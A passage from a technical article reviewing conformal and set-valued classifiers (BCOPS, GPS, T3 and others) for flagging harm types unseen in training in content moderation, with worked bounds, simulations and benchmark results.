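where s limits how complicated h_k can be. For s = 1 and ζ = 0.05, r(ζ) is about 34.65. With 500 examples, the margin is about 1.55, so the bound says nothing, since an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. With 10,000 examples the margin is still 0.35, and it falls below 0.05 only at about 480,000 examples per category. Wang and Qiao suggest making the training target stricter by the size of the margin, but for a 5% error level this is possible only with more than 480,000 examples.

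The bound shows that GPS approaches its target as data accumulate. To give GPS the same finite-sample coverage guarantee as BCOPS, a developer can treat h_k as a score and calibrate it by rank. Wang and Qiao calibrated GPS and all its competitors in a similar way in their experiments. A developer can then choose between the two methods by comparing how many novel inputs each detects.

### Unseen digits and an unseen sound

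Wang and Qiao's most informative test used handwritten digits from zip codes, with 256 features per image. The known classes were the digits 0, 6, 8 and 9, with about 500 to 580 training examples each. The other six digits appeared only in the test data. A second test used recordings of speech sounds, with "sh" as the unseen class. Both tests had a coverage target of 99%, and the results are averages over 200 repetitions.

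| Method | Uses unlabelled data? | Unseen digits detected | Average labels per known digit | Unseen sound detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density estimation | No | 3.2% | 2.69 | 25.1% |
| One-class support vector machine | No | 8.2% | 2.42 | 53.0% |
| BCOPS with random forests | Yes | 46.9% | 1.47 | 68.4% |
| Two-class support vector machine | Yes | 62.8% | 1.37 | 88.1% |
| GPS | Yes | 64.7% | 1.26 | 98.2% |
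| GPS with feature selection | Yes | 71.7% | 1.15 | 95.8% |

On the digits, every method's coverage was between about 97% and 99.7% for every known class, so an operator who checked only coverage would have seen little difference between a method that caught 3% of the unseen digits and one that caught 72%.

Most of the improvement seems to come from using unlabelled data at all. A support vector machine is a classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide margin. The one-class version uses only one category's examples and draws a region around them. The two-class version separates labelled examples from unlabelled data, as BCOPS does. Switching to the two-class version raised detection on the digits from 8% to 63%, and GPS without feature selection added only two percentage points more. BCOPS can use any classifier, so its lower score here may have more to do with random forests than with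 BCOPS itself. Wang and Qiao also wrote their own implementation of BCOPS.

Unlabelled data are not always necessary. In one of Wang and Qiao's simulations, the novel class formed a ring outside all the known classes in two features, and the other 98 features were noise. The one-class support vector machine, which used no unlabelled data, detected 98.8% of the novel inputs, while BCOPS, which uses unlabelled data, detected 26.4%.

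Some coverage figures are below the 99% target. The lowest is 97.0%, for one digit under GPS with feature selection, and with 200 repetitions this shortfall is too large to be chance. Wang and Qiao used the same calibration data to choose each method's settings, picking those that gave the smallest sets, and then to set the thresholds. The rank argument requires a score fixed before calibration, so this reuse probably accounts for some of the shortfall. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing the settings on separate data.

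Novel inputs were very common in these tests. The average set sizes and detection rates imply that unseen digits made up at least 73% of the digit test data and that "sh" made up more than a third of the speech data.

### Neural network versions

Kernel methods compare each input with many stored examples, which takes a lot of computation on large datasets. *Deep Generalized Prediction Set Classifier and Its Theoretical Guarantees* (Wang and Qiao, 2024) introduced DeepGPS, which learns the acceptance regions with a neural network. A weighted loss tightens the regions, which gives smaller sets and better detection. Wang and Qiao prove that the average set size approaches the smallest that the chosen kind of network can achieve while meeting each class's accuracy target. They also report that DeepGPS outperformed its baselines on several benchmark datasets.

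Wang and Qiao (2025), in *Generalized Prediction Set with Bandit Feedback*, adapted the approach to a stream of inputs with very limited labels. The system proposes one label for an input and learns only whether that label was right. A moderator gives this kind of feedback by answering "yes" or "no" to "Is this fraud?" Wang and Qiao list content moderation, including detecting new types of harmful content, as an application, but their experiments used only images. In one experiment, the known classes were six kinds of animal and the novel classes were four kinds of vehicle.

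This version, called BanditGPS, adds a separate penalty for returning any label at all:

max(0, 1 + the largest h_k(x))

A developer can put more weight on this penalty to detect more novel inputs, or more weight on average set size to get fewer labels per input. In the image tests, giving the penalty more weight raised detection but also made the sets larger. Coverage of the worst-covered class approached the 95% target as training went on. BanditGPS also detected more novel images than an earlier method that Wang and Qiao had extended to return empty sets.

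The coverage guarantee is an average over the whole stream. Coverage for category k could fall short by up to C/(Tηp_k), where T is the number of steps, η is a learning rate, p_k is the category's share of inputs and C is a bound on the weights that enforce accuracy. These weights stayed below 6 in the experiments. With C = 6, a million steps and a learning rate of 0.001, the shortfall could be 6 percentage points for a category with 10% of the inputs. For a category with 0.1% of the inputs, the formula gives 600 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. Many harm categories are about that rare, so an operator would want to add a rank-based calibration step.

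### Wrong labels reduce detection before they reduce coverage

People who label harmful content make mistakes and disagree. Barreto de Farias and de Castro (2025), in *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, tested how such errors affect BCOPS. They replaced a share of the training labels with random ones in Guan and Tibshirani's two-class simulation, a ten-class simulation and MNIST, with a coverage target of 95%.

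Coverage was stable up to about 40% noise in the two-class simulation, and average coverage almost never fell below the target in the other two tests. But detection of novel inputs dropped sharply within the first 10% of noise in all three tests, then recovered somewhat as the noise increased.

The cause is probably the same as with the cake recipe mislabelled as self-harm, which lowered that category's threshold. A larger calibration set does not fix this if the share of mislabelled examples stays the same. At an error level of 5%, benign prompts mislabelled as fraud could set the fraud threshold on their own once they made up more than 5% of the fraud examples.

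Random errors are the simplest case, but moderation errors are more likely to confuse neighbouring categories, such as harassment and hate. A hate post mislabelled as harassment would probably lower the harassment threshold much less than a cake recipe with the same wrong label. Having a second person check the lowest-scoring calibration examples in each category would still be worthwhile, because they set the threshold.

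### When the new harm is still rare

Fraud and self-harm should be easy to rule out for a ghost message. The benign class is harder to rule out, because most traffic is benign and the message resembles some of it.

Take a part of the input space where the benign density is 0.001, the density of ghost messages is 1, and other categories are negligible. Suppose too that nearly all the rest of the traffic is benign. The ratio that BCOPS tries to estimate is then

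f_benign/f_test = 0.001 / ((1 − ε) × 0.001 + ε × 1)

| Ghost messages as a share of traffic (ε) | Per million inputs | f_benign/f_test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.91 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 0.99 |

A typical benign prompt has a ratio of about 1. When ghost messages are 5% of traffic, their ratio is 0.02, so a threshold that keeps 95% of benign prompts should easily exclude them. When they are 0.001% of traffic, their ratio is 0.99, which no real classifier could reliably distinguish from 1. Raising the threshold would also remove the benign label from ambiguous benign prompts long before it excluded ghost messages this rare. For example, if half the messages that resemble a question about sleeping pills come from people at risk, the benign ones among them have a ratio of about 0.5.

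The result depends on how the share ε compares with the ratio of benign to ghost density, which is one in a thousand here. If ghost messages were much less like benign traffic and that ratio were one in a million, the ratio of benign density to the density of all unlabelled traffic would be about 0.09 even at ε = 0.001%. But the classifier would still have to learn the difference from ten messages in a million, or five in each half of the data. The smallest novel share in the BCOPS and GPS tests described here was far larger, at 3.5% for the unseen network attacks. Complaints would probably reveal ghost messages before they made up that much of a platform's traffic.

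An operator could draw the unlabelled data from a source where new harms are more concentrated, such as posts that users have reported. Coverage would be unaffected, because the labelled examples still set the thresholds. If ghost messages were one in 100,000 of all posts but one in 100 of reported posts, the ratio in the example would fall from 0.99 to about 0.09, provided the other reported posts resembled ordinary traffic. But they probably differ from it, and the classifier might learn to exclude heated but permitted arguments instead. The classifier would also miss harms that nobody reports, such as a message to a widow who may not know that a chatbot wrote it.

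Another option is a score that does not depend on unlabelled traffic. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *MMDCP*, keep Guan and Tibshirani's mixture model but measure how far an input is from the average of each category. They divide the distance in each feature by the category's standard deviation, then sum the squares. The method does not split the labelled data, and Lin and colleagues criticise BCOPS because its results can change with the random split. However, their proof of finite-sample coverage assumes that the true averages and standard deviations are known. In practice the estimates use the labelled examples but not the new input, so the two are no longer exchangeable. Distance from an average also seems a poor fit for the benign class, which is so varied, with recipes, computer code and letters of condolence, that a ghost message may be no farther from its average than an ordinary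 recipe is.

When little is known about current traffic, Guan and Tibshirani suggest a compromise that uses the density of the training data as the weight μ(x) but never lets the weight fall below a floor c. With a floor of 0.05, the ratio in the example becomes 0.001/0.05, or 0.02, which is what BCOPS would get if ghost messages made up 5% of traffic. The floor would work from the first ghost message. But the developer would have to know where the training density falls below the floor, and for text with hundreds of features, that requires the density estimation that BCOPS was designed to avoid.

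## What the accuracy guarantee says about a harm never seen in training

Class-conditional coverage limits the share of messages in each known category that are wrongly flagged as anomalies to at most α. This guarantee doesn't apply to messages from a harm type never seen in training, because they belong to none of the known categories. The detection rate for a new harm type can be anywhere from 0 to 100%, depending on where its messages fall relative to the acceptance regions of the known categories.

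### An example with bell curves

Suppose a filter reduces every input to one number. Benign inputs follow the bell curve N(0,1), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fraud follows N(6,1). At an error level of 5%, the region for each class holds the middle 95% of its members. The filter keeps "benign" for numbers from −1.96 to 1.96 and "fraud" for numbers from 4.04 to 7.96. Every other number gets the empty set.

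A novel class appears with the same spread but a different centre. If the centre is 3, halfway between the known classes, about 15% of the novel class falls in the benign region and 15% in the fraud region. The filter flags the other 70%.

Regions based on p(k | x), which only compares the known categories with one another, also meet the same coverage target. They are one-sided here, assigning "benign" to every value below 1.645 and "fraud" to every value above 4.355.

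| Centre of the novel class | Detection rate with central regions | Detection rate with one-sided regions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 17% | 26% |
| 3 | 70% | 82% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Both filters have exactly 95% coverage for benign inputs and for fraud, but one catches nearly every member of the class at 12 and the other almost none.

The detection rate also depends on the error level. With central regions, the rate for the class at 3 is 70% at an error level of 5% and 33% at 1%. At 0.1% it is practically zero, because the two regions have grown until they overlap and leave no gap between the known classes.

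The detection rate can also fall below α. A novel class centred at 0 with half the usual standard deviation would get the empty set about once in 11,000 inputs, whereas benign inputs get it once in 20. A harm that consists of very ordinary requests could likewise be flagged less often than permitted traffic.

### A ceiling on the detection rate

The guarantee does imply an upper limit on detection. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to the same event. Take the event that the filter returns the empty set. Benign inputs have at most an α chance of it, so a novel class at distance d from the benign class has at most an α + d chance. The same argument works for every known category, and the nearest one gives the lowest limit:

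detection rate ≤ α + the smallest total variation distance between the novel class and any known class

This holds for any filter that meets the coverage target, however its developer trained it. (For one particular calibration set, the category's actual false-flag rate replaces α.)

For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centres m apart, the distance is 2Φ(m/2) − 1, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. A novel class centred at 0 has a distance of zero from the benign class, so its ceiling is 5%, which both filters reach. At 1 the distance is 0.38 and the ceiling is 43%, compared with 17% for the central regions. At 3 the ceiling is 92%. At 12 the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit.

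The distance has to be measured on the filter's input. Suppose that some users ask for a message in a dead relative's voice to keep for themselves, which the platform permits, while others plan to send the message to the widow. If neither group mentions its plans, their prompts may look the same, in which case the filter will flag both groups at the same rate.

For a class as varied as benign traffic, this gives a second ceiling, which can be much lower. If the permitted look-alikes make up a share w of benign traffic, flagging them uses up the benign class's allowance of false flags, so

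detection rate ≤ α / w

If look-alikes make up 10% of benign traffic and the error level is 5%, the filter can detect at most half of the ghost messages. If look-alikes make up only 1%, it could detect every ghost message, but only by also flagging every look-alike. Benign coverage could still be 95% or more, because it is an average over all benign inputs. If the operator then lowered the error level to 0.1% to reduce false alarms, the filter could detect at most 10% of the ghost messages.

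### Where the other novel inputs go

When the classifier doesn't return the empty set for an unseen harm, it gives the harm at least one label, and the consequences depend on which. The last column of this table shows the results for the 8,753 unseen attacks in Guan and Tibshirani's network test, where normal connections stand in for the benign class.

| Prediction set | Blocking | Discovering a new category | Unseen attacks |
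|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Depends on whether the filter holds flagged inputs until review | The best opportunity, since a reviewer sees the input as an anomaly | 8,581 |
| Known harms only | Works, under the wrong name | Poor, since the case joins an existing queue | 1 |
| Benign only | Fails | Fails | 171 |
| Benign and a known harm | Depends on the policy for ambiguous inputs | Possible, if a reviewer can answer "neither" | 0 |

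BCOPS failed to flag 172 of the unseen attacks, and all but one of these passed as normal traffic. The ordinary random forest in the same test labelled about 47% of the unseen attacks as known attacks. A system using it would have blocked those attacks without giving anyone reason to suspect they were new.

The detection rate counts only the top row, so two filters, or two harms, can have the same rate but very different results. In the bell-curve example, the central regions flag 17% of a novel harm whether it is at 1 or at 7. But most of the harm at 1 passes as benign, while the filter labels most of the harm at 7 "fraud" and blocks it.

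For blocking, then, only the benign region matters. An operator could ignore the harm regions and block every input without a benign label, which would also block up to a fraction α of benign traffic. The ceiling for this policy depends only on how far the novel harm is from the benign class, so a close resemblance to fraud would not lower it.

A new harm is harder to discover when it resembles a known category. A ghost message that includes the widow's address may go to the doxxing queue, where a reviewer can correctly confirm a privacy violation without noticing the new harm. Operators could find some of the new harms that the empty set misses by sampling blocked cases from each queue and checking whether the queue's category describes the main harm.

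### Inputs with more than one harm

In the theory so far, each input has exactly one true category, but a single message can threaten someone and publish their address. A set containing "harassment" and "privacy" therefore does not show whether the message belongs to only one of these categories or both.

The coverage guarantee still holds if the developer calibrates each category on all of its members, including those that also belong to other categories. For the privacy category, the rank argument requires only that privacy violations be exchangeable with one another. The limit on false flags also holds, because an empty set omits every true label.

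However, the guarantee for a category is an average, so it can hide poor results where categories overlap. If 10% of privacy violations are also harassment, the filter could drop the privacy label from half of those and from none of the others, and privacy would still have 95% coverage. Treating every combination as its own category would prevent this, but 11 harm categories have 2,047 possible combinations, and each would need at least 19 calibration examples at an error level of 5%.

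Overlap also violates the assumption in the mixture model behind BCOPS that the known categories' shares of traffic and the novel share sum to one. Suppose 3% of traffic is fraud and 2% is harassment, with 1% counted in both. The two categories cover 4% of traffic, but their shares add up to 5%. A developer who estimated the novel share by subtracting the known categories' shares from 100% could then underestimate it by one percentage point, enough to miss a novel class that makes up 1% of traffic.

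When a novel harm occurs together with a known one, the guarantee makes the anomaly flag less likely to be raised. A ghost message that includes the widow's address, for example, is also a privacy violation. Coverage requires the filter to keep the privacy label on at least 95% of privacy violations, and the filter flags an anomaly only when an input's label set is empty. If the message keeps its privacy label, that label is correct, but the filter doesn't flag the new harm.

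### Why no method can guarantee detection of every new harm

Replacing conformal prediction with a better method would not supply the missing lower bound on detection. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied detectors that train only on known classes. They call detection learnable if, for every combination of known and novel classes under consideration, the detector's error approaches the lowest that its family of rules can achieve as the number of training examples grows.

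They prove that if any combination of known and novel inputs is possible, detection is not learnable for any family of detectors that can both accept and reject inputs. The difficulty arises when known and novel inputs occur in the same part of the input space. The best rule there is to accept everything if novel inputs are rare and to reject everything if they are common. The training data are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to determine which rule is better.

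Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result that holds even when known and novel classes never overlap. It applies to families of rules that have a finite VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility), can accept infinitely many inputs, and can reject any given input. A finite VC dimension is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the restriction on the family of rules and let the number of training examples depend on the distributions, instead of requiring one number that works for all of them. Detection was still not always learnable, because any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many pairs of known and novel classes, including pairs in which the novel class lies in the small gaps between the examples.

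The result changes if every novel input is more than a distance τ from every input the known classes can produce. The detector can then accept whatever lies within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and it wrongly rejects fewer known ones as training examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri also obtain positive results for non-overlapping classes when the density of either the known or the novel data cannot change too abruptly.

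These assumptions seem plausible for a photograph of a boxing match among pictures of animals, but much less plausible for ghost messages, which may use the same words as a permitted request. Text has one theoretical advantage, because there are only finitely many texts up to a given length, and Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be learnable in a finite space without overlap. But their result requires a family containing almost every possible rule, and with so little structure, a detector would have to memorise the permitted texts one by one.

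Detection can still succeed for a particular harm. The central regions in the bell-curve example caught 70% of the class at 3 without any information about it. But the theorems show that guaranteeing detection requires some assumption about the new harm, and researchers have tried several.

### Guaranteeing detection from the share of novel inputs

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, assume that the developer knows how common novel inputs are, or at least an upper bound. Their method needs a clean sample of known inputs and an unlabelled sample that includes some novel ones. An anomaly detector gives every input a score, with higher scores for stranger inputs. Write F(t) for the share of a group that scores t or lower, and ε for the novel share of the unlabelled sample. Then

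F_mixed(t) = (1 − ε) F_known(t) + ε F_novel(t)

and therefore

F_novel(t) = (F_mixed(t) − (1 − ε) F_known(t)) / ε

The developer can estimate every term on the right-hand side, which gives an estimate of the score distribution for a class with no labelled examples. To detect 95% of novel inputs, the method sets t to the highest threshold at which F_novel(t) is at most 5%.

Suppose that 1% of traffic is novel, and that 94% of the clean sample and 93.11% of the unlabelled sample score below some threshold. Then F_novel is (0.9311 − 0.99 × 0.94)/0.01, or 5%, so this threshold would catch 95% of novel inputs and also flag 6% of known ones. If chance raised the unlabelled share from 93.11% to 93.21%, the estimate of F_novel would triple to 15%, because dividing by a small ε magnifies every sampling error.

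The required sample size reflects this. If the method aims to miss a share q of novel inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ it will miss no more than q + d, provided that each sample has more than

½ ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/d)² × ((2 − ε)/ε)²

inputs. For 95% confidence of detecting at least 90% of novel inputs, with q and d both at 5%, the formula gives these sizes:

| Novel share of the unlabelled sample | Inputs needed in each sample |
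|---|---|
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 1% | 35 million |
| 0.1% | 3.5 billion |
| 0.001% | 35 trillion |

The formula requires far more data than the method needed in one simulation. With a novel share of 1%, a target of 98% and 10,000 inputs in each sample, Liu and colleagues detected 93.2% of novel inputs on average and falsely flagged 6.5% of known ones. The formula would have required about 6.4 million inputs per sample to guarantee the detection rate that 95 of their 100 runs reached. With only 100 inputs per sample, average detection fell to 71%.

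This method reverses the conformal guarantee. It fixes the detection rate, and the false-alarm rate then depends on the quality of the score. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022) reports false-alarm rates from 0.06% to 85.05% on six standard datasets, with a detection target of 95%. On some problems, a high false-alarm rate is unavoidable. In the bell-curve example, even the best possible rule would have to flag 74% of benign inputs to catch 95% of the novel class centered at 1.

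An upper bound on the novel share preserves the guarantee, as long as known inputs tend to get lower anomaly scores than the mixture, but a loose bound causes many more false alarms. Suppose the developer assumes a share twice as large as the true one. Half of the inputs that the method treats as novel are then ordinary. Missing at most 5% of that combined group means missing at most 10% of its ordinary half, so with large samples the method has to flag at least 90% of ordinary traffic. Even when Liu and colleagues overstated shares of 10%, 20% or 40% by no more than one percentage point, false alarms rose by as much as 24.6 percentage points, while detection improved by at most 4.7.

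The data alone don't determine the true share of novel traffic. Liu and colleagues explain that reassigning some ordinary traffic to the "novel" part of the mixture gives another valid description of the same data, and so does calling all of it novel. Without further assumptions, we can estimate only the smallest share consistent with the data, and that estimate would be too low if a new harm resembled permitted traffic.

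BCOPS's estimate of its own detection rate avoids this ambiguity by assuming that novel inputs never occur where members of a known category are dense. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, Guan and Tibshirani prove that the estimated shares of the known categories approach the true shares as the amount of data grows. The result doesn't give a margin of error for a given sample size.

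They also estimate a false labelling rate, the share of labelled inputs that are novel, and suggest that a developer could choose α to keep it below a limit such as 10%. In the network test it was about 0.07%. For rare harms, though, the rate is low however badly the filter performs. If one input in 100,000 is a ghost message, a filter that misses all of them has a false labelling rate of only about 0.001%.

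Liu and colleagues also assume that future novel inputs will come from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled sample, so their guarantee does not cover a harm that first appears after the sample was collected. They add that this kind of guarantee makes no sense against an adversary.

### Testing for a new label with past surprises

Xie and colleagues assume that the whole labelled history is exchangeable with the new input and its label, so new categories have to appear now in the same way as they did before. Their method can then learn from how new categories appeared in the past, and it needs neither a known share nor a gap between classes.

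A label is new if it appears exactly once in the history extended by the new input, and that one appearance is the new input itself. Under exchangeability, a label that appears once is equally likely to be in any position. The chance that the latest label is new is therefore the expected share of one-off labels in the extended history. This leads to a p-value for the hypothesis that the new input has a new label:

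(M₁ + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of past inputs and M₁ is the number of labels that occur exactly once among them. It is closely related to the Good–Turing estimator, which statisticians use to estimate the chance that the next animal in a survey belongs to an unseen species. If reviewers have labelled 99,999 inputs and used 39 of their labels only once, the p-value is 40/100,000, or 0.04%.

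The method depends on how reviewers record labels. A filter with a fixed list of a dozen well-filled categories has no one-off labels, so its p-value is always the minimum, 1/(n + 1). New categories then appear to be very rare, but the reviewers had no way to record one. The test could be informative only if reviewers wrote their own descriptions of unusual cases and used them consistently.

Its guarantee is also weaker than it may appear. For any cut-off u, the probability that an input has a new label and the test rules this out is at most u. This does not limit how often the test fails when the label is new. If new labels make up 0.04% of inputs and the cut-off is 1%, the test can rule out "something new" every time and still satisfy the guarantee. Xie and colleagues prove that, in an adjusted version of the method, the joker (their symbol for unseen labels) disappears from the prediction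 sets as new labels become rare. They present this as protection with no drawback in the long run, but it is a serious drawback for an operator looking for rare new harms.

One component of a more elaborate version of the test gives a stronger result by comparing the new input's features with those of past one-off cases. It uses a score that is higher for inputs that resemble the common categories. If the new input has a new label, it is exchangeable with the one-off cases. Suppose there are 99 such cases, and the filter rules out "something new" only when at most four of them score at least as high as the new input. Then at least 95% of inputs with new labels will keep "something new" in their sets.

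This is a true lower bound on detection if "benign or something new" counts as detection. It needs no estimate of the novel share, but it does not limit how many benign inputs would also keep the joker. It also requires new harms to statistically resemble past harms seen only once, which might not be true of a harm that became possible only when a chatbot gained a new feature.

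## Whether unseen harms look unusual to a text classifier

No theorem establishes whether messages from a new harm type will fall outside every acceptance region, so this has to be tested on real text. No published study seems to have tested BCOPS, GPS or a similar set-valued method with a harm category left out of the training data. The available evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns detectors that separate safe text from everything else.

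Several studies are related to this question but don't answer it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes an outlier detector for online comments, with a threshold that limits false flags to 10% of non-toxic comments. It flags 70% of toxic comments, but its score comes from a model that had already learned to recognise toxicity, so they were not a novel class. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) uses conformal prediction to estimate how much human annotators would disagree about a comment, which is a measure of ambiguity rather than novelty. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) flags unfamiliar prompts, using a threshold set on its training data. But the unfamiliar prompts in its continual-learning test were ten types of jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training),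 and a new jailbreak is often a new way to ask for a known harm.

### A detector trained only on safe text

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim that harm looks unusual. Its method, T3, learns only from safe text and treats any text that differs greatly from it as a possible threat. In effect, T3 has one known class, benign text. It works in four steps.

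1. Three text encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) each turn a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get embeddings that are close together.
2. T3 draws a ball around every text in a reference set of safe text, just large enough to reach that text's k nearest neighbours in the set. It then computes two features for a new text. "Precision" records whether the text falls inside any of these balls, and "density" reflects how many of them it falls inside.
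3. T3 also draws a ball around the new text, just large enough to reach its k nearest neighbours among the other texts under test. "Recall" is the share of reference texts inside this ball, and "coverage" records whether there is at least one. (This coverage has nothing to do with class-conditional coverage.)
4. Four features from each of three encoders make 12 numbers. A density model fitted to safe text scores how typical those 12 numbers are. One version of T3 uses a mixture of bell curves, and the other uses a one-class support vector machine.

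A developer could calibrate this score by rank to guarantee class-conditional coverage for the benign class. Ganguly and colleagues instead measure how well the score separates harmful text from safe text, using two standard metrics. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen safe one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The false positive rate at 95% detection is the share of safe text that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful text.

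Ganguly and colleagues define the second figure in this way, but their results seem to give the reverse, the share of harmful text that T3 misses when it flags 5% of safe text. The printed rates correspond to whole numbers of texts in the harmful test sets, such as 2 of 46 and 133 of 600, but not in the safe ones. If this reading is right, subtracting each rate from 100% gives the detection rate at an error level of 5%.

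### Good at slurs, poor at plain requests

This table gives the range across T3's two versions, with detection rates worked out on that reading.

| Harmful text | Safe text from the same collection? | AUROC | Detected at a 5% error level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six toxicity and hate speech sets | No | 0.92–0.99 | 79–98% |
| Policy violations in five domains, such as code and HR | No | 0.96–0.998 | 85–99.6% |
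| HILL (requests disguised as study questions) | No | 0.98 | 96% |
| AdvBench | No | 0.96–0.97 | 83–84% |
| OR-Bench (toxic part) | Yes | 0.91–0.93 | 75–78% |
| WildGuardMix (human-labelled part) | No | 0.86–0.89 | 62–63% |
| JailbreakBench | No | 0.76–0.86 | 46–55% |
| HarmBench | No | 0.76–0.81 | 33–42% |
| MaliciousInstruct | No | 0.76–0.83 | 32–41% |
| BeaverTails | No | 0.61–0.73 | 12–22% |
| XSTest | No | 0.58–0.68 | 12–19% |
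| HH-RLHF | Yes | about 0.5 | Not reported |

With the support vector machine, T3 had an AUROC above 0.96 on all six toxicity sets and beat nearly every filter trained on harmful examples. It did worse than several of those filters on XSTest and BeaverTails. DuoGuard, a small filter of that kind, had an AUROC of 0.84 on XSTest and 0.85 on BeaverTails. T3's detection rate on XSTest was only about three times the rate at which it flags safe text. A ghost message is a polite request in ordinary words, so the lower half of the table is probably a better guide to it than the toxicity sets.

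Ganguly and colleagues also tried a dozen older out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods, which score how much an input differs from the reference data. On the toxicity sets, the distance to the nearest safe neighbours gave an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84 but missed more than 80% of harmful text. On plainly worded harmful instructions, many methods scored below 0.5, worse than guessing. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding is from the average, adjusted for the spread in each direction, had an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench. At a 5% error level, it would have caught one of the 520 prompts.

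An AUROC that low means the harmful prompts looked more typical of safe text than most safe text did. A short, direct instruction is probably typical of what people ask an assistant, whatever its content. Nine of the twelve methods were designed for images and had to be rebuilt for text, which may explain some of the poor scores, but Mahalanobis distance did not need rebuilding.

How the printed rates are interpreted matters most for OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Ganguly and colleagues present T3's result there as a 75% reduction in needless refusals compared with older methods. If the rates are actually shares of missed harm, every method flags 5% of the harmless prompts by construction, and the 75% reduction is in missed harm.

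### Help from the other texts in the test

Two of T3's four features, recall and coverage, depend on the other texts being tested. When Ganguly and colleagues removed these two features, the reported rate rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35% in four tests.

The reason is easiest to see for coverage. It is zero only if the new text's k nearest neighbours, among the reference and test texts together, are all test texts. Let r be the density of safe text at that point divided by the density of all test text. This is the same ratio that BCOPS estimates for the benign class. With equal numbers of reference and test texts, each near neighbour is a test text with probability 1/(1 + r), so the chance that coverage is 1 is about

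1 − (1/(1 + r))^k

For an ordinary benign prompt, r is about 1, and with k = 5 the chance is 97%. In the earlier example, ghost messages made up 5% of traffic, r was 0.02 and the chance is 9%, so coverage would help a great deal. If ghost messages made up 0.001% of traffic, r would be 0.99 and the chance would again be 97%, so coverage would provide almost no information about them.

Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024) introduced the method for images in *Forte*. They acknowledged that recall and coverage make it a two-sample test, which compares two collections. They argue that this is usually no problem in production, where incoming data include both familiar and unfamiliar items, but this assumes that there are enough unfamiliar items. Harmful prompts made up 29% of the OR-Bench test and 16% of the HILL test, a far larger share than any new harm would make up in live traffic.

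Precision and density do not have this weakness, and T3 would still have detected 65% to 79% of the harmful text in the four tests with those two features alone. Batch effects therefore explain only part of its success on toxic text. Ganguly and colleagues did not report this comparison for XSTest or BeaverTails.

### Harmful text or text from somewhere else

In most of the T3 tests, the safe text came from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, collections of instructions and questions for AI assistants. The harmful text came from other collections, including toxicity sets made up largely of social media posts and online comments. A detector could score well on such a test by detecting differences in length, format or topic that are unrelated to harm.

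T3's parent method, Forte, can certainly do this. Ganguly and colleagues used it to compare MRI scans from two public collections and separated them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.999 for two of its three density models. They took the result as a sign of batch effects, meaning differences in how each study produced its scans, and suggested using Forte to find them. By the same logic, a high AUROC on hate speech would partly measure how much tweets differ from instructions, regardless of harm.

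*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how easily a model can tell text collections apart, using 18 collections containing 105,000 prompts. These included AdvBench, HarmBench and Dolly, which the T3 tests also used. A simple classifier identified a prompt's collection with 89% accuracy from a language model's internal activations, and with 97% accuracy from a sparse version of them. Six of the collections contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so identifying any of these 11 collections was enough to label the prompt correctly.

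Fomin then trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts. AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, and 0.912 when they came from a new collection. Removing the directions in the activations that best predicted a prompt's collection made detection on new collections slightly worse, because those directions overlapped with the ones that indicated malice. These classifiers learned from malicious examples, so T3's performance may drop by a different amount. An AUROC of 0.912 is still high, which suggests that malicious prompts from different collections have something in common.

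Three of T3's better results are hard to interpret for the same reason:

- **Policy violations.** The tests included prompts that broke rules about code or HR, but apparently no matching set of permitted questions about code or HR. A detector that reacted to the subject would have scored just as well.
- **WildGuardMix.** This collection has safe prompts of its own, but Ganguly and colleagues took the safe half of the test from their usual mixture. They also counted every adversarial prompt as harmful, including any that the collection's labels mark as harmless.
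- **HILL.** T3 missed only two of the 46 disguised requests, which take forms such as "I am studying chemistry, explain this reaction". The safe text was a sample from Dolly. Without genuine study questions in the same style, the test can't show whether T3 detected the harmful intent or the disguise.

The two tests that used a single collection gave very different results. On OR-Bench, T3 learned from 3,500 of the benchmark's harmless prompts and then separated 1,500 others from 600 toxic ones, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93. This is the best evidence that T3 can detect harm itself, although the benchmark's developers may have produced the harmless and toxic prompts in different ways. HH-RLHF contains pairs of chatbot replies and records which one people preferred. Ganguly and colleagues treated the preferred replies as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, and no method did significantly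 better than chance. But people also reject replies for being unhelpful, so this test is a poor measure of harm detection.

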